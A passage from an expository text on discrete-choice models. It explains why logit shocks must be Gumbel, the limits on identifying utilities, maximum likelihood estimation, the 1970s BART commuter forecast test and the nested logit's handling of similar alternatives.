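The second factor does not depend on i, so drivers, tram passengers and bus passengers all have the same distribution of utility, with a mean of 2.98. The average shock in favour of the chosen mode is 2.98 for the few people who take the bus and 0.98 for drivers. Choice data cannot confirm that the distributions are the same, because such data do not record how satisfied anyone is.

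### Alarm clocks

In 1959 Luce asked which distribution of Thurstone's inner responses would reproduce Luce's own ratio formula. Eric Holman and Anthony Marley found that the Gumbel distribution does, for choice sets of any size, and Luce and Patrick Suppes reported Holman and Marley's result in 1965. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) gives a version of the proof that avoids most of the algebra.

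The derivation starts from the exponential distribution, which describes the wait for an event that is equally likely to happen at any moment. If Y is a standard exponential waiting time, then −ln Y has the standard Gumbel distribution. The option with the highest V_i − ln Y_i is the one with the lowest Y_i / exp(V_i). Dividing a waiting time by exp(V_i) makes the event exp(V_i) times as frequent.

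Suppose each mode of transport has an alarm clock that goes off at random, at an average rate of 7.39 times an hour for the car, 2.72 for the tram and once for the bus. The commuter takes whichever mode's alarm rings first. At any moment, the chance that the car's alarm will ring next is its share of the total rate, 7.39/11.11, or 0.665.

### Why the shocks have to be Gumbel

Holman and Marley had shown that Gumbel shocks are sufficient for the logit formula, but not that they are necessary. McFadden argued in *Conditional Logit Analysis* that independent, identically distributed shocks must be Gumbel if the choice probabilities satisfy the formula. His proof compares two choices that are equivalent under the formula.

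In one, a commuter chooses between a car and m trams that all have the same V. In the other, she chooses between the car and a single tram with m times the weight, whose systematic utility is therefore V_tram + ln m. The formula gives the car the same share in both cases:

exp(V_car) / (exp(V_car) + m exp(V_tram)).

Suppose that the shocks have some unknown distribution F, and let d = V_car − V_tram. The car beats m independent trams with probability ∫ F(t + d)^m f(t) dt, and beats the single strong tram with probability ∫ F(t + d − ln m) f(t) dt. These must be equal for every value of d. If two functions can have equal averages at every d only by being the same function, it follows that

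F(x)^m = F(x − ln m) for all x.

This equation determines F. Setting x = 0 gives F(−ln m) = F(0)^m. Using n trams instead of m and setting x = ln n gives F(ln n) = F(0)^(1/n). Putting the two steps together,

F(ln n − ln m) = F(0)^(m/n).

So F(x) equals F(0) raised to the power exp(−x) whenever x is the logarithm of a fraction. Such values of x lie arbitrarily close to every number and F never decreases, so the equation holds for every x. Writing F(0) as exp(−α) gives F(x) = exp(−α exp(−x)), which is a Gumbel distribution shifted by ln α.

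The proof requires that d can take any value and that the choice set can hold any number of trams. It also requires the distribution of the shocks to be what McFadden called translation complete. This means that the zero function is the only function whose average under the distribution stays zero however far the distribution is shifted. A uniform distribution between −1 and 1 does not meet this condition, because the average of sin(πx) is zero wherever the distribution is centred. The Gumbel and normal distributions both meet it.

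### Pairs are not enough

Yellott, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, showed that if shocks are independent and identically distributed, and choices from pairs and triples follow the logit formula, the shocks must be Gumbel. This result does not require very large choice sets or the assumption of translation completeness.

Choices between pairs are not enough to show that the shocks are Gumbel, because they depend only on the difference between the two shocks. Ernest Adams and Samuel Messick proved in 1957 that such a model satisfies Luce's formula for pairs if and only if this difference is logistic. But different shock distributions can produce the same distribution of differences. The simplest example is the mirror image of the Gumbel, which has its long tail on the left. Reversing the sign of both shocks reverses the sign of their difference, and the logistic curve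 is symmetric, so every pairwise share stays the same.

With three options, the two models give different probabilities. For systematic utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the mirror-image Gumbel gives the car 70.2 per cent, the tram 24.5 and the bus 5.3, while the logit formula gives 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0. Yellott also cites a distribution that the statistician R. G. Laha constructed in 1964. The difference between two independent draws from it is logistic, although it is neither a Gumbel nor the mirror image of one. Its formula fills at least a page, and Yellott remarked that nobody would be tempted to base a theory of choice on it.

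Triples provide more information because two of the differences share an option. A high shock for the car lowers both tram minus car and bus minus car, so the joint distribution of these two differences depends on the distribution of a single shock. Yellott proved that the joint distribution determines the shock distribution, up to its mean and scale, if the shock distribution's characteristic function is never zero. The characteristic function, which describes a distribution as a combination of waves, is never zero for the Gumbel.

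For distributions that lack this property, Yellott left the question open and guessed that triples would still be enough, but he soon found a counterexample. *A note on equivalent Thurstone models* extends it by showing that, for any number n, there are two different types of shock that give the same choice probabilities whenever there are n options but different ones when there are n + 1, though this does not affect the Gumbel.

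The normal distribution is unusual in that choices between pairs of alternatives are enough to identify it. In 1936 Harald Cramér proved that if the sum of two independent variables is normal, then both variables are normal, and the same holds for a difference. Thurstone had assumed something similar in 1927, before it was proved.

### Cups of coffee

Yellott also looked for a reason to choose the Gumbel without first assuming Luce's formula. Suppose someone can have one drink, and the options are a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. If she is instead offered ten identical servings of each, but may still take only one, it seems natural that her chance of having coffee should not change.

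If every cup has its own independent shock, only the Gumbel meets this requirement. The best of k cups of coffee has a shock with distribution F(x)^k. For the shares to stay the same, multiplying the number of cups may shift this distribution but must not change its shape or spread, so F(x)^k must equal F(x + b) for some b that depends on k. Only the Gumbel satisfies this equation for every k. If the shocks have an upper limit, the drink with the highest V takes almost the whole market as the number of cups grows, because the best cup of each drink ends up with a shock close to the limit.

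The argument is elegant, but it assumes that identical cups have independent shocks, which is odd. A person who feels like coffee this morning would like any of ten identical cups equally. The cups' shocks should therefore be equal, and multiplying the cups would leave her choice unchanged whatever the distribution. McFadden's m trams raise the same problem. Both theorems show which distribution independent shocks must have if we also want constant odds or stable shares, but they give little reason to think that real shocks have that distribution.

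If the shocks need not be independent, a good fit to the logit formula does not prove that they are Gumbel. Suppose we start with independent Gumbel shocks, and each commuter's mood adds the same random amount to the utility of every mode of travel. The combined shocks are correlated and their distribution can have almost any shape, but the effect of mood cancels when the commuter compares modes, so the shares still follow the logit formula exactly.

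### Additivity

Adding the shock to V is less restrictive than it looks. Multiplying every utility by a positive shock gives the same model, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing which option is best. More generally, Yellott cites a result by Michael Levine that a single change of scale can give independent random utilities distributions of the same shape, differing only in location, only if their cumulative distributions never cross. A ferry that half of commuters love and half hate breaks this condition, because its distribution crosses that of a bus that everyone feels roughly indifferent about.

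The more doubtful part of the assumption is that the shocks do not depend on the attributes in V. The commuter in the earlier example lost 0.04 units of utility per minute. Suppose this figure varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the analyst uses the average for everyone. The shock for a 45-minute bus ride then includes a part with a standard deviation of 0.9, compared with 0.4 for a 20-minute drive. For someone who dislikes travelling more than average, this part is negative in both shocks. The shocks are therefore correlated, and their spreads differ because they depend on travel time.

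### Independence and equal spread

The logit model mishandles near-duplicates because its shocks are independent, not because they follow a Gumbel distribution. If commuters choose among a car and two identical buses, all with the same V, each option gets a third of them whatever distribution the independent shocks have, because nothing distinguishes one option from another. Heckman likewise points out that a model with normal shocks can handle near-duplicates only if tastes vary between people or the shocks are correlated.

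Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, offered such a model, with normal shocks that can be correlated and tastes that can differ between people. They described the conditional logit as "extremely attractive because of its computational simplicity" but thought constant odds quite unrealistic in many settings. The flexibility of their model requires an integral with one dimension fewer than the number of options, which Heckman notes is hard to evaluate when there are many.

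The requirement that shocks be identically distributed restricts only their shape and spread, because each option's own constant absorbs any difference in average shocks. Suppose, however, that the shocks are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for car and tram and 3 for the bus. With the same systematic utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the car beats the tram 76 per cent of the time but beats the bus only 74 per cent of the time, even though the bus has the lowest V. This could not happen with identically distributed shocks, since a larger lead in V would always mean a larger share. A logit fitted to these pairwise choices would underpredict the bus's share against the car and overpredict its share against the tram, which beats the bus 62 per cent of the time.

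### The shape of the shocks

The table below shows how much the results depend on the shape of the Gumbel distribution. It keeps V at 2, 1 and 0 and gives every shock the Gumbel's variance of 1.645. In the last row, the shocks follow an exponential distribution, which is often used to model waiting times.

| Shocks | Car against tram only | Car | Tram | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 73.1% | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
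| Normal | 70.9% | 65.7% | 26.1% | 8.2% |
| Mirror-image Gumbel | 73.1% | 70.2% | 24.5% | 5.3% |
| Exponential | 77.1% | 69.8% | 21.3% | 8.9% |

Gumbel and normal shocks give shares that differ by less than two percentage points when all three modes are available. An analyst would also estimate V separately under each assumption, which would bring the shares closer still. With independent normal shocks, the odds of car to tram are nearly constant, at 2.44 to 1 without the bus and 2.52 to 1 with it. In 1959 Luce published a table showing how similar his pairwise predictions were to Thurstone's. The biologist Richard Dawkins later proposed a threshold model that is equivalent to exponential shocks when there are two options. According to Yellott, Dawkins's model, Luce's and Thurstone's all fitted Dawkins's pairwise-choice data very well.

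The tails differ more. If one option leads another by 6 units, about 1 person in 400 will choose the weaker option under the logit, compared with about 1 in 2,100 under normal shocks with the same variance. The shape of the shock distribution therefore matters most for products with tiny market shares and for forecasts far outside the range of the data.

The asymmetry of the Gumbel distribution also matters if a survey asks people which option they like least. With V at 2 for the car, 1 for the tram and 0 for the bus, 70 per cent of commuters would name the bus, 24 per cent the tram and 5 per cent the car. The odds of naming the tram rather than the car are then 4.6 to 1, but they are only 2.7 to 1 if the bus is not on the list. Removing the bus would not change the odds between the tram and the car if the same people were naming their favourite.

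Luce had proved in 1959 that his axiom could not hold for both best and worst choices in any model of Thurstone's kind, unless all the options were equally popular. He found this puzzling. The Gumbel model fails because finding the lowest utility is the same as finding the highest after reversing every sign, and a reversed Gumbel is not a Gumbel. Yellott suggested reversing only V when people name the worst option and leaving the shocks unchanged. This restores constant odds, but it makes little sense if shocks are lasting tastes. A commuter who loves reading on the bus would become more likely to name the bus as the best way to travel, and also more likely to name it as the worst.

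### What shares cannot reveal

An analyst can recover systematic utilities from observed shares only after fixing the distribution of the shocks. Sørensen and Fosgerau show that choice probabilities identify V when that distribution is known. In the logit, the calculation is simply V_i − V_j = ln(P_i/P_j).

An analyst cannot tell from a single set of shares which shock distribution to use. Norets and Takahashi (2013), in *On the surjectivity of the mapping between utilities and choice probabilities*, proved that if the shocks have a density, suitable values of V can produce any choice probabilities. Both the logit and a model with normal shocks can therefore fit shares of 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 per cent perfectly.

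The fitted utilities will differ by more than a change of units. Suppose that 73.1 per cent of commuters choose the car when the only alternative is the tram, and 88.1 per cent choose it when the only alternative is the bus. With Gumbel shocks, the car's utility lead over the bus is twice its lead over the tram. With normal shocks it is 1.9 times as large, and with exponential shocks 2.3 times. If the tram and the bus differ from the car only in travel time, an analyst would draw three different conclusions about how the burden of travel grows with each extra minute.

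In 1988 the economist Charles Manski proved that the coefficients in V cannot be identified if the analyst assumes only that the shocks average zero at every value of the attributes. Magnac and Maurin (2007) call this a "fundamental impossibility result". It holds however widely the attributes vary, so more data on attributes do not solve the problem by themselves.

An example shows why the assumption is so weak. Suppose that 60 per cent of commuters drive and 40 per cent take the bus, although the bus has a systematic advantage of 5 units. This is possible if the drivers have unobserved reasons worth 6 units in favour of the car, and the bus riders have unobserved reasons worth 9 units in favour of the bus. The average across all commuters is 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 9, which is zero. With other values in place of 6 and 9, the same shares could be consistent with a systematic advantage of any size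 for either mode.

Stronger assumptions let an analyst infer more from choices. If the median difference between the shocks is zero, a majority of drivers does imply that the car has the higher V. If the shocks are completely independent of the attributes, an analyst can learn something about both the coefficients and the shape of the distribution from how the share of drivers changes with fares and times. But the differences in the value of time described above violate this independence. In practice, as *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* (2024) notes, econometricians generally assume a specific distribution from the start.

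Choice probabilities are usually derived from utility maximisation. Koning and Ridder (2003), in *Discrete choice and stochastic utility maximization*, instead asked whether given choice probabilities could have come from it, by looking at how the probabilities vary with the average utilities of the options. They built a sequence of tests, each relying on fewer assumptions than the last. In their empirical application, even the least demanding test rejected random utility maximisation. This result may not hold in other markets, and badly measured average utilities could also lead to a rejection. Still, fitting a logit would have hidden the conflict, because a fitted logit is consistent with utility maximisation whatever the data look like.

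## Estimating the model and testing it on San Francisco commuters

The earlier examples used invented weights for minutes and dollars. To estimate real weights, an analyst records what each person chose and the attributes of every option available to her, then finds the coefficients β that make those choices most probable. In the early 1970s McFadden's team at Berkeley did this for commuters around San Francisco Bay, shortly before a new railway opened. The railway was not among the options in the data, and once it was running the team could compare the model's predictions with what people did.

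### Maximum likelihood

Let x_nj stand for the attributes of option j for person n, and let c be the option she chose. The conditional logit gives her choice the probability exp(x_nc'β) / Σ exp(x_nj'β). If people choose independently of one another, the probability of all the observed choices together is the product of these terms. Its logarithm, the log-likelihood, is easier to work with:

LL(β) = Σ_n [x_nc'β − ln Σ_j exp(x_nj'β)].

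The second term in the brackets is the person's log-sum. Its derivative with respect to a coefficient is the average of that attribute over her options, weighted by their choice probabilities. At the maximum the derivative of the whole expression is zero, so

Σ_n x_nc = Σ_n Σ_j P_nj x_nj.

The left side sums an attribute over the options people chose, and the right side is the total the model predicts. So if travel time and cost are attributes, the estimated model exactly reproduces the average time and cost of the chosen trips.

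Suppose 200 commuters choose between a car and a bus that cost the same. For half of them, the bus takes 10 minutes longer, and 40 take it. For the other half, it takes 30 minutes longer, and 20 take it. The bus riders spend a total of 40 × 10 + 20 × 30 = 1,000 extra minutes. If V depends only on minutes, the model predicts the same total when the coefficient is −0.0454. With that coefficient, it predicts 38.8 riders in the first group and 20.4 in the second, or 59.2 riders instead of 60. If the bus has its own constant, the predicted number of riders must also match the actual number. The coefficient on minutes becomes −0.049, the constant is 0.085, and the model predicts exactly 40 and 20 riders.

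A model with a constant for every mode but one always matches the modes' shares in the sample used to estimate it. The estimation method guarantees this match, so it is not evidence for the model, and a real test requires other data.

### When the maximum is unique

For a single coefficient, the second derivative of the log-likelihood is

−Σ_n Σ_j P_nj (x_nj − m_n)²,

where m_n is the weighted average of the attribute over person n's options. Each inner sum is a variance, which cannot be negative, so the function never curves upwards. With several coefficients, the same is true along any straight line through the possible values of β. A computer can therefore start anywhere and climb, without any risk of stopping at a lower peak. The curvature also does not depend on what people chose, a property that McFadden credited in his 1976 survey with making efficient programs possible.

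The log-likelihood can still reach its maximum at more than one set of coefficients. If fares are proportional to minutes on every trip in the data, an analyst can raise the fare coefficient and lower the time coefficient by an offsetting amount without changing any choice probability. The maximum is unique only if no weighted combination of attributes is equal across all the options in each person's choice set.

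The function may also keep rising without reaching a maximum. If everyone in the sample took the faster mode, making the coefficient on minutes more negative always makes their choices more probable, so no finite value is best. The constant for a mode that nobody chose has no best finite value either. A finite maximum exists only if, for every set of weights other than all zeros, at least one person chose an option that scores below another option available to them.

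A sharper peak gives a more precise estimate. In the example without a constant, the second derivative at the maximum is about −17,000. The standard error is one over the square root of 17,000, or 0.0077, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.060 to −0.030.

An older method avoids the iterative search that maximum likelihood requires. In 1944 the statistician Joseph Berkson proposed grouping people who face the same options, taking the logarithm of the odds in each group, and fitting a weighted regression to the results. McFadden reported that in simulations with grouped data, this method generally gave estimates with less variance but more bias than maximum likelihood, and a similar average squared error. But with more than three or four explanatory variables, it is often impossible to form satisfactory groups, since few commuters, for example, share the same walking time,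 waiting time, fare, wage and number of cars.

### Using only some of the options

A household looking for a home in a large city may choose from tens of thousands of dwellings, and calculating the log-likelihood requires the attributes of all of them. McFadden showed in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* (1978) that the model can be estimated from a sample of the dwellings if IIA holds.

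Suppose a household chose dwelling i from the full choice set C, and the analyst then draws a smaller set D by some known rule. Let π(D | i) be the probability of drawing D when the household chose i. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the household chose i, given that the analyst drew D, is

π(D | i) P(i | C) / Σ π(D | j) P(j | C),

where the sum covers only the dwellings in D. Under the logit, every P(j | C) has the same denominator, the sum over all the dwellings in the city. It cancels, leaving

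exp(V_i + ln π(D | i)) / Σ exp(V_j + ln π(D | j)).

This is a conditional logit on the small set, with a correction term ln π added to each V. Maximising the log-likelihood gives consistent estimates of β, which converge to the true values as the number of households grows. The only condition on the sampling rule is that if it can produce D when the household chose i, it must also be able to produce D when the household chose any other dwelling in D.

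The correction drops out if π(D | j) is the same for every j in D, which McFadden called the uniform conditioning property. The simplest rule of this kind is to keep the chosen dwelling and add one other at random. If the city has J dwellings, the probability of drawing a given pair is 1/(J − 1), whichever of the two the household chose.

Other sampling rules need the correction. Suppose a town has 900 flats and 100 houses, and the analyst pairs each chosen flat with a random house and each chosen house with a random flat. If households do not care which type they live in, 90 per cent will live in flats, and an analyst who ignores the sampling rule will conclude that they prefer a flat to a house at odds of nine to one. Adding ln 900 to the V of the flat and ln 100 to that of the house removes the error. The analyst can instead give flats their own constant, which will absorb the difference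 of ln 9, but the constant will then no longer measure how much people like flats.

Sampling makes the estimates somewhat less precise. In *A Convenient Method for the Estimation of the Multinomial Logit Model*, D’Haultfœuille and Iaria (2015) measured this loss for people who choose repeatedly and have permanent tastes for each option. Given how many times a person chose each option, the order of her choices does not depend on those tastes, so each possible order can be treated as an option in a conditional logit. With ten choices among five options, there can be more than 100,000 orders.

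In simulations with 1,000 people, using every order took about 19 minutes on a desktop computer and estimated a coefficient of −2 with a standard deviation of 0.07. Sampling 10,000 orders per person took less than six minutes and raised the standard deviation to 0.10. Sampling 2,500 took less than two minutes and raised it to 0.18. When each person made eleven choices, the computer ran out of memory without sampling.

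The analyst can also sample people according to what they chose, since it is cheaper to find bus passengers on a bus than by knocking on doors. If the survey includes bus passengers at five times the rate of drivers, the odds of bus to car in the sample are five times too high. Under the logit, this adds ln 5, or 1.61, to the bus's constant and doesn't change the other coefficients. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences noted in its paper on the Nobel Prize that IIA also allows an analyst to study two options using only the people who chose one or the other.

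All these shortcuts depend on IIA. McFadden warned that similar dwellings in the same community probably share unobserved attributes, which makes the assumption hard to defend in the housing market, for which he had developed the method.

### A model of the trip to work

The new railway was the Bay Area Rapid Transit system, or BART. Its planners expected it to reduce urban sprawl and draw commuters out of their cars, according to ACCESS Magazine (2016). Most travel forecasts at the time came from gravity models, which divide a city into zones and assume that traffic between two zones rises with their size and falls with the travel time between them. McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, objected that such models discard the details of individual trips, such as whether a car is available when needed, and can hardly predict the effects of opening a new line. The official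 1973 forecast, which he described as a loose gravity calculation with "a dollop of BART boosterism", put BART's share of all work trips at about 15 per cent.

Kenneth Train, an economist on the Berkeley project, described the rival model in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (1977). He estimated it from 771 workers in a 1972 sample. Of these, 429 drove alone, 178 shared a car, 134 walked to a bus and 30 drove to one. The attributes included the cost of the trip, the time spent in the vehicle, walking, and waiting for a transfer, the number of transfers, and the interval between buses. The model also used facts about the household and the workplace, such as income, the number of people who could drive, and the number of cars per driver. It had 22 coefficients, including constants for three of the four modes.

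Ten more minutes of walking per round trip halved the odds of taking the bus. If a household with two drivers had two cars instead of one, the odds of driving alone rather than walking to a bus were about twelve times as high. Income had no clear effect beyond its influence on wages and car ownership, which were already in the model.

The log-likelihood was −1,069.0 with all the coefficients at zero, almost exactly what a model would score by giving each of four modes a probability of one quarter. It rose to −595.8 at the maximum, which means that the fitted model gave the chosen mode a probability of 0.46, on a geometric average. Train reported a likelihood ratio index of 0.44, which is one minus the ratio of the two log-likelihoods. Much of the improvement over equal probabilities comes from knowing that most people drive. In his 1976 survey, McFadden defined the index by comparison with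 a model that contains only the constants. Such a model would score about −844 here if everyone had all four modes available, and the index would be 0.29. The fitted model gave the highest probability to the chosen mode for 68 per cent of commuters, but guessing "drives alone" for everyone would have been right for 56 per cent.

### The value of a minute

Train divided the cost of each trip by the worker's after-tax wage per minute, which gives the number of minutes she has to work to pay for the trip. The coefficient on this number was −0.0284, and the coefficient on minutes in the car was −0.0644.

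Both numbers depend on the scale of the shocks, so neither means much alone, but the scale cancels out of their ratio. If the drive gets a minute shorter, V stays constant when the cost rises by 0.0644/0.0284, or 2.27 minutes of pay. Commuters therefore valued time in the car at 227 per cent of their wage. A commuter earning $6 an hour after tax would have paid $13.60 to avoid an hour of driving.

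The same calculation gives 91 per cent of the wage for time on a bus, 190 per cent for waiting at a transfer and 243 per cent for walking. Train found some of these values, especially the one for driving, higher than expected. The estimates are also imprecise. The standard error of the figure for driving is about 71 percentage points, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 88 to 366 per cent of the wage. The interval for time on a bus runs from 18 to 164 per cent.

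Although these intervals overlap, Train could reject the hypothesis that a minute in a car and a minute on a bus had the same coefficient. Both values of time are calculated by dividing by the coefficient on cost, and much of their uncertainty comes from that coefficient. An error in it moves both values in the same direction, so it adds little uncertainty about the difference between them.

People would pay more to avoid a minute in their own car than a minute on a bus. Train's explanation was that driving in rush-hour traffic is tiring, while many drawbacks of public transport, such as discomfort or fear of crime, do not grow much with the length of the ride. The constants capture those drawbacks, and the coefficients on minutes measure only the burden of one more minute. When Train forced the car and bus time coefficients to be equal, the estimated values of time for the same 771 commuters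 fell. That difference could have changed a decision about whether a faster road was worth building.

### Predicting a mode that nobody had used

The 1972 data could show how much commuters disliked walking or waiting, but could not provide a constant for BART. Train split BART into three options, according to whether people reached the station on foot, by bus or by car, and calculated the travel times and costs of each. He had to assume that, apart from time and cost, these options were like buses. He therefore gave driving to BART the same constant as driving to a bus, and gave the other two options the constant for walking to a bus, which was zero.

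With the constants settled, IIA allowed Train to account for the new options just by adding three terms to the denominator of the logit formula. He applied the formula to a sample of workers from 1975, when BART was running. The percentages in his tables imply that the sample contained 635 people. He repeated the calculation without the option of walking to BART, which left 631 people.

| Mode | Predicted, all modes | Actual, all modes | Predicted, without walking to BART | Actual, without walking to BART |
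|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 21.0% | 21.6% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus, on foot | 11.4% | 10.7% | 12.5% | 10.8% |
| Bus, by car | 2.2% | 1.4% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| BART, on foot | 7.5% | 0.6% | – | – |
| BART, by bus | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| BART, by car | 3.9% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.2% |
| All BART | 12.3% | 6.8% | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| All public transport | 25.9% | 18.9% | 21.3% | 18.4% |

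The test became famous for how closely the model predicted BART's share. McFadden wrote that the prediction was 6.3 per cent, the actual share was 6.2, and the team had been "spot on". His figures for all the modes match the two right-hand columns of the table. Train had produced those figures by dropping from the sample the four people who walked to BART, and dropping that option from everyone else's choice set. He did this after finding that the predicted share for walking to BART was twelve times too high.

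When every mode was included, the model predicted a 12.3 per cent share for BART, nearly double the actual share and closer to the official forecast of 15 per cent than to the outcome. The two forecasts are not strictly comparable, since the official one covered all work trips in the region. The forecast with every mode included is still the better test of whether the model could predict demand for the new railway, because nobody could have known in 1972 which option to leave out.

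Even in the right-hand columns, the near-perfect match for BART is partly luck. Only 39 of the 631 commuters used it, so chance alone could have put the observed share anywhere from about 4.3 to 8.1 per cent, and uncertainty in the coefficients adds to the possible error. The model underpredicted driving alone by 4.1 points and overpredicted public transport as a whole by 2.9 points. Each of these errors is about twice the standard error from sampling, so they are harder to attribute to chance.

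### Why the model expected too many passengers

McFadden conceded that the team had been right partly "for the wrong reasons". By his account, the team had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport, and so underestimated how much BART would depend on passengers who arrived by car or bus. It had also expected too many people to keep using buses once the trains were running.

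Train's analysis suggests that part of the problem was inaccurate data on walking times. The team had computer simulations of the transport network as it was in 1965 and as planners imagined it for 1980. To describe 1975, it took the 1980 version and removed the bus lines that did not exist yet, but it did not lengthen the walks to the remaining stops. Bus services hardly changed between 1972 and 1975, yet the average walk to a bus was 1.78 times as long in the 1972 data as in the 1975 data. If a round trip involved 18 minutes of walking and the data showed only 10, the model overstated the odds of taking the bus rather than driving by nearly three-quarters.

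This error can explain why the model predicted too many bus passengers, but not why it predicted that so many people would walk to BART, since the planners had known fairly accurately where the stations would be. Train therefore estimated a new model from the 1975 sample. Its constant for walking to BART was significantly below zero, the value he had borrowed from the bus, so something the model did not measure was putting people off.

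Train suspected that commuters might find the walk to BART stations worse, since car parks surrounded many of them. He tested whether commuters valued walking, waiting, the interval between services or time on board differently for BART than for buses, and found no significant differences. But the sample contained only 43 BART passengers, four of whom had walked to the station, so the test could easily have missed such differences.

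No amount of data from 1972 could have revealed the right constant. McFadden later recommended asking people what they would do in carefully described hypothetical situations, which gives some evidence of how they perceive a product before it exists. The model also used a single set of coefficients for all commuters, which left differences in their tastes in the shocks and may have added to the forecast errors.

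IIA could also have caused the error, because it makes a logit predict too many passengers for a group of similar options, such as the five forms of public transport. Train compared the logit with two models in which commuters first decide between driving alone, sharing a car and public transport, and then choose a particular bus or train. The logit overpredicted public transport use by 37 per cent. The model that represented public transport by its most likely option alone overpredicted it by 35 per cent, and the one that used the log-sum of all the available options overpredicted it by 22 per cent. Train concluded that IIA was not a primary cause of the error. That seems to understate its role a little, because the log-sum version removed about two-fifths of the excess while using the same faulty walking times.

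## Similar alternatives and the nested logit

IIA makes the logit convenient, but it also leads to absurd predictions when two options are nearly the same, which is the best-known objection to the model.

### From Beethoven to buses

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the objection in 1960, in a review of Luce's book. *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (Kruis, Maris and colleagues, 2019) quotes his example, in which someone chooses between three records. One is a Debussy quartet, and the other two are of Beethoven's eighth symphony, played by the same orchestra under different conductors. The listener chooses the Debussy over either Beethoven three times in five, and is evenly split between the two Beethovens. Luce's formula must then give the records weights of 3, 2 and 2, so the chance of Debussy falls from 3/5 to 3/7 when all three are available. Adding a second recording of the same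 symphony therefore makes the listener more likely to choose Beethoven than Debussy.

McFadden restated the problem as a choice of how to travel to work. Suppose commuters split evenly between a train and a red bus when nothing else runs, and evenly between the train and a blue bus. They do not care about colour, so they also split evenly between the two buses. Under IIA, these ratios stay the same when all three run, so each option gets a third of the commuters and the buses' combined share rises from a half to two-thirds. But the second bus gives nobody a new reason to avoid the train, so half the commuters should still take the train and a quarter should take each bus. Bierlaire, in *Nested logit*, uses a car in place of the train and concludes that, under IIA, a city could raise public transport's share from 50 to 66 per cent by painting some of its buses a different colour.

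A second bus usually makes service more frequent, which attracts passengers. The analyst should record this effect as a shorter wait, which raises V for both buses. Repainting half of an existing fleet doesn't shorten the wait, so one can't use more frequent service to defend the logit's prediction that repainting would attract passengers.

The analyst could also count the two buses as one option. This works for exact duplicates, but not for two conductors or two bus lines, which are similar but not identical. Most real cases are like this, and people seem to treat them as Debreu expected. Kruis and colleagues report that comparable experiments have confirmed his intuition.

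### A different distribution does not help

The earlier example of a car and two identical buses showed that independent and identically distributed shocks of any shape lead to equal thirds. Giving the options different values of V does not solve the problem, as McFadden showed in his 1976 survey using a result by the psychologist Amos Tversky. Suppose commuters choose among a train, a red bus and a blue bus, and each option enters the formula only through its own average value. If more commuters choose the train than the red bus, the train must have the higher value, so any third option must do worse against the train than against the red bus. But we expect the blue bus to get exactly half the commuters against either one. Models of this type, including Thurstone's simplest case with independent normal shocks of equal spread, therefore cannot fit the shares we expect.

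Utility maximisation can fit them easily. Suppose a quarter of commuters have each of these rankings:

- train, red bus, blue bus
- train, blue bus, red bus
- red bus, blue bus, train
- blue bus, red bus, train

Commuters split evenly between any two of the options, and half take the train when both buses also run. In this population, anyone who prefers one bus to the train also prefers the other bus to the train. The shocks for the two buses are therefore correlated, which the conditional logit rules out.

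### Shared shocks

The nested logit allows this correlation. The analyst sorts the options into groups, called nests, and splits the shock into two parts. If option i belongs to nest m, its utility is

U_i = V_i + η_m + ν_i.

The first part, η_m, is the same for every option in the nest, and might represent how much a commuter likes reading on buses. The second part, ν_i, is specific to option i, and might represent the appeal of riding with a friend who takes the red bus. The ν_i are independent Gumbel shocks with scale 1 − σ, where σ is the similarity parameter, between 0 and 1. The shared part has whatever distribution makes the total, η_m + ν_i, a standard Gumbel shock. When σ is zero, the shared part disappears and the model is the ordinary logit. As σ approaches 1, almost all of the shock is shared.

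Bierlaire derives the choice probabilities in two steps. Among options in the same nest, η_m cancels, which leaves a logit with scale 1 − σ:

P(i | m) = exp(V_i/(1 − σ)) / exp(I_m), with I_m = ln Σ exp(V_j/(1 − σ)),

where the sum covers the options in the nest. McFadden called I_m the inclusive value. It is the log-sum of the nest, measured in units of the smaller shocks.

The second step compares the best options of the different nests. The best option in nest m has a utility of (1 − σ)I_m, plus η_m, plus a Gumbel shock with scale 1 − σ. The last two terms add up to a standard Gumbel shock, so the choice between nests is a logit too:

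P(m) = exp((1 − σ)I_m) / Σ exp((1 − σ)I_l),

where the sum covers all the nests. The probability of choosing option i is P(i | m) × P(m).

In the bus example, set every V to zero and put the two buses in one nest and the train in another. The inclusive value of the buses is ln 2, so their nest competes with the train as if it were a single option with a utility of (1 − σ) ln 2. Hence

P(train) = 1 / (1 + 2^(1−σ)).

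| Similarity σ | Train | Each bus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 29.3% |
| 0.9 | 48.3% | 25.9% |
| approaching 1 | 50% | 25% |

With σ at 0.5, the red bus loses 41 per cent of its passengers when the blue bus enters service, and the train loses only 17 per cent. Under the logit, each would lose a third. Other models can also give the train any share between 0.33 and 0.5. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) describes one, a small modification of Luce's model based on two cognitive systems.

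The correlation between the shocks is 1 − (1 − σ)², where σ is the similarity parameter. This is the shared fraction of the variance, since the total shock has a variance of π²/6 and the individual part has a variance of (1 − σ)²π²/6. The result agrees with Bierlaire's formula. A σ of 0.5 therefore means a correlation of 0.75, so σ is not itself the correlation, although McFadden described it that way for the case of two options.

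Similarity matters most when an option disappears. In the earlier example, car, tram and bus have systematic utilities of 2, 1 and 0. If the tram and the bus are in a nest with σ at 0.5, the car gets 71.8 per cent of commuters, the tram 24.8 and the bus 3.4. If the tram then closes, the bus's share rises to 11.9 per cent, so about a third of the tram's passengers switch to it. The logit predicts the same share for the bus after the closure, but that is a rise from 9.0 per cent, so only one tram passenger in eight switches. A planner who relied on the logit would expect too many extra cars and too few extra bus passengers.

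### Estimating the similarity

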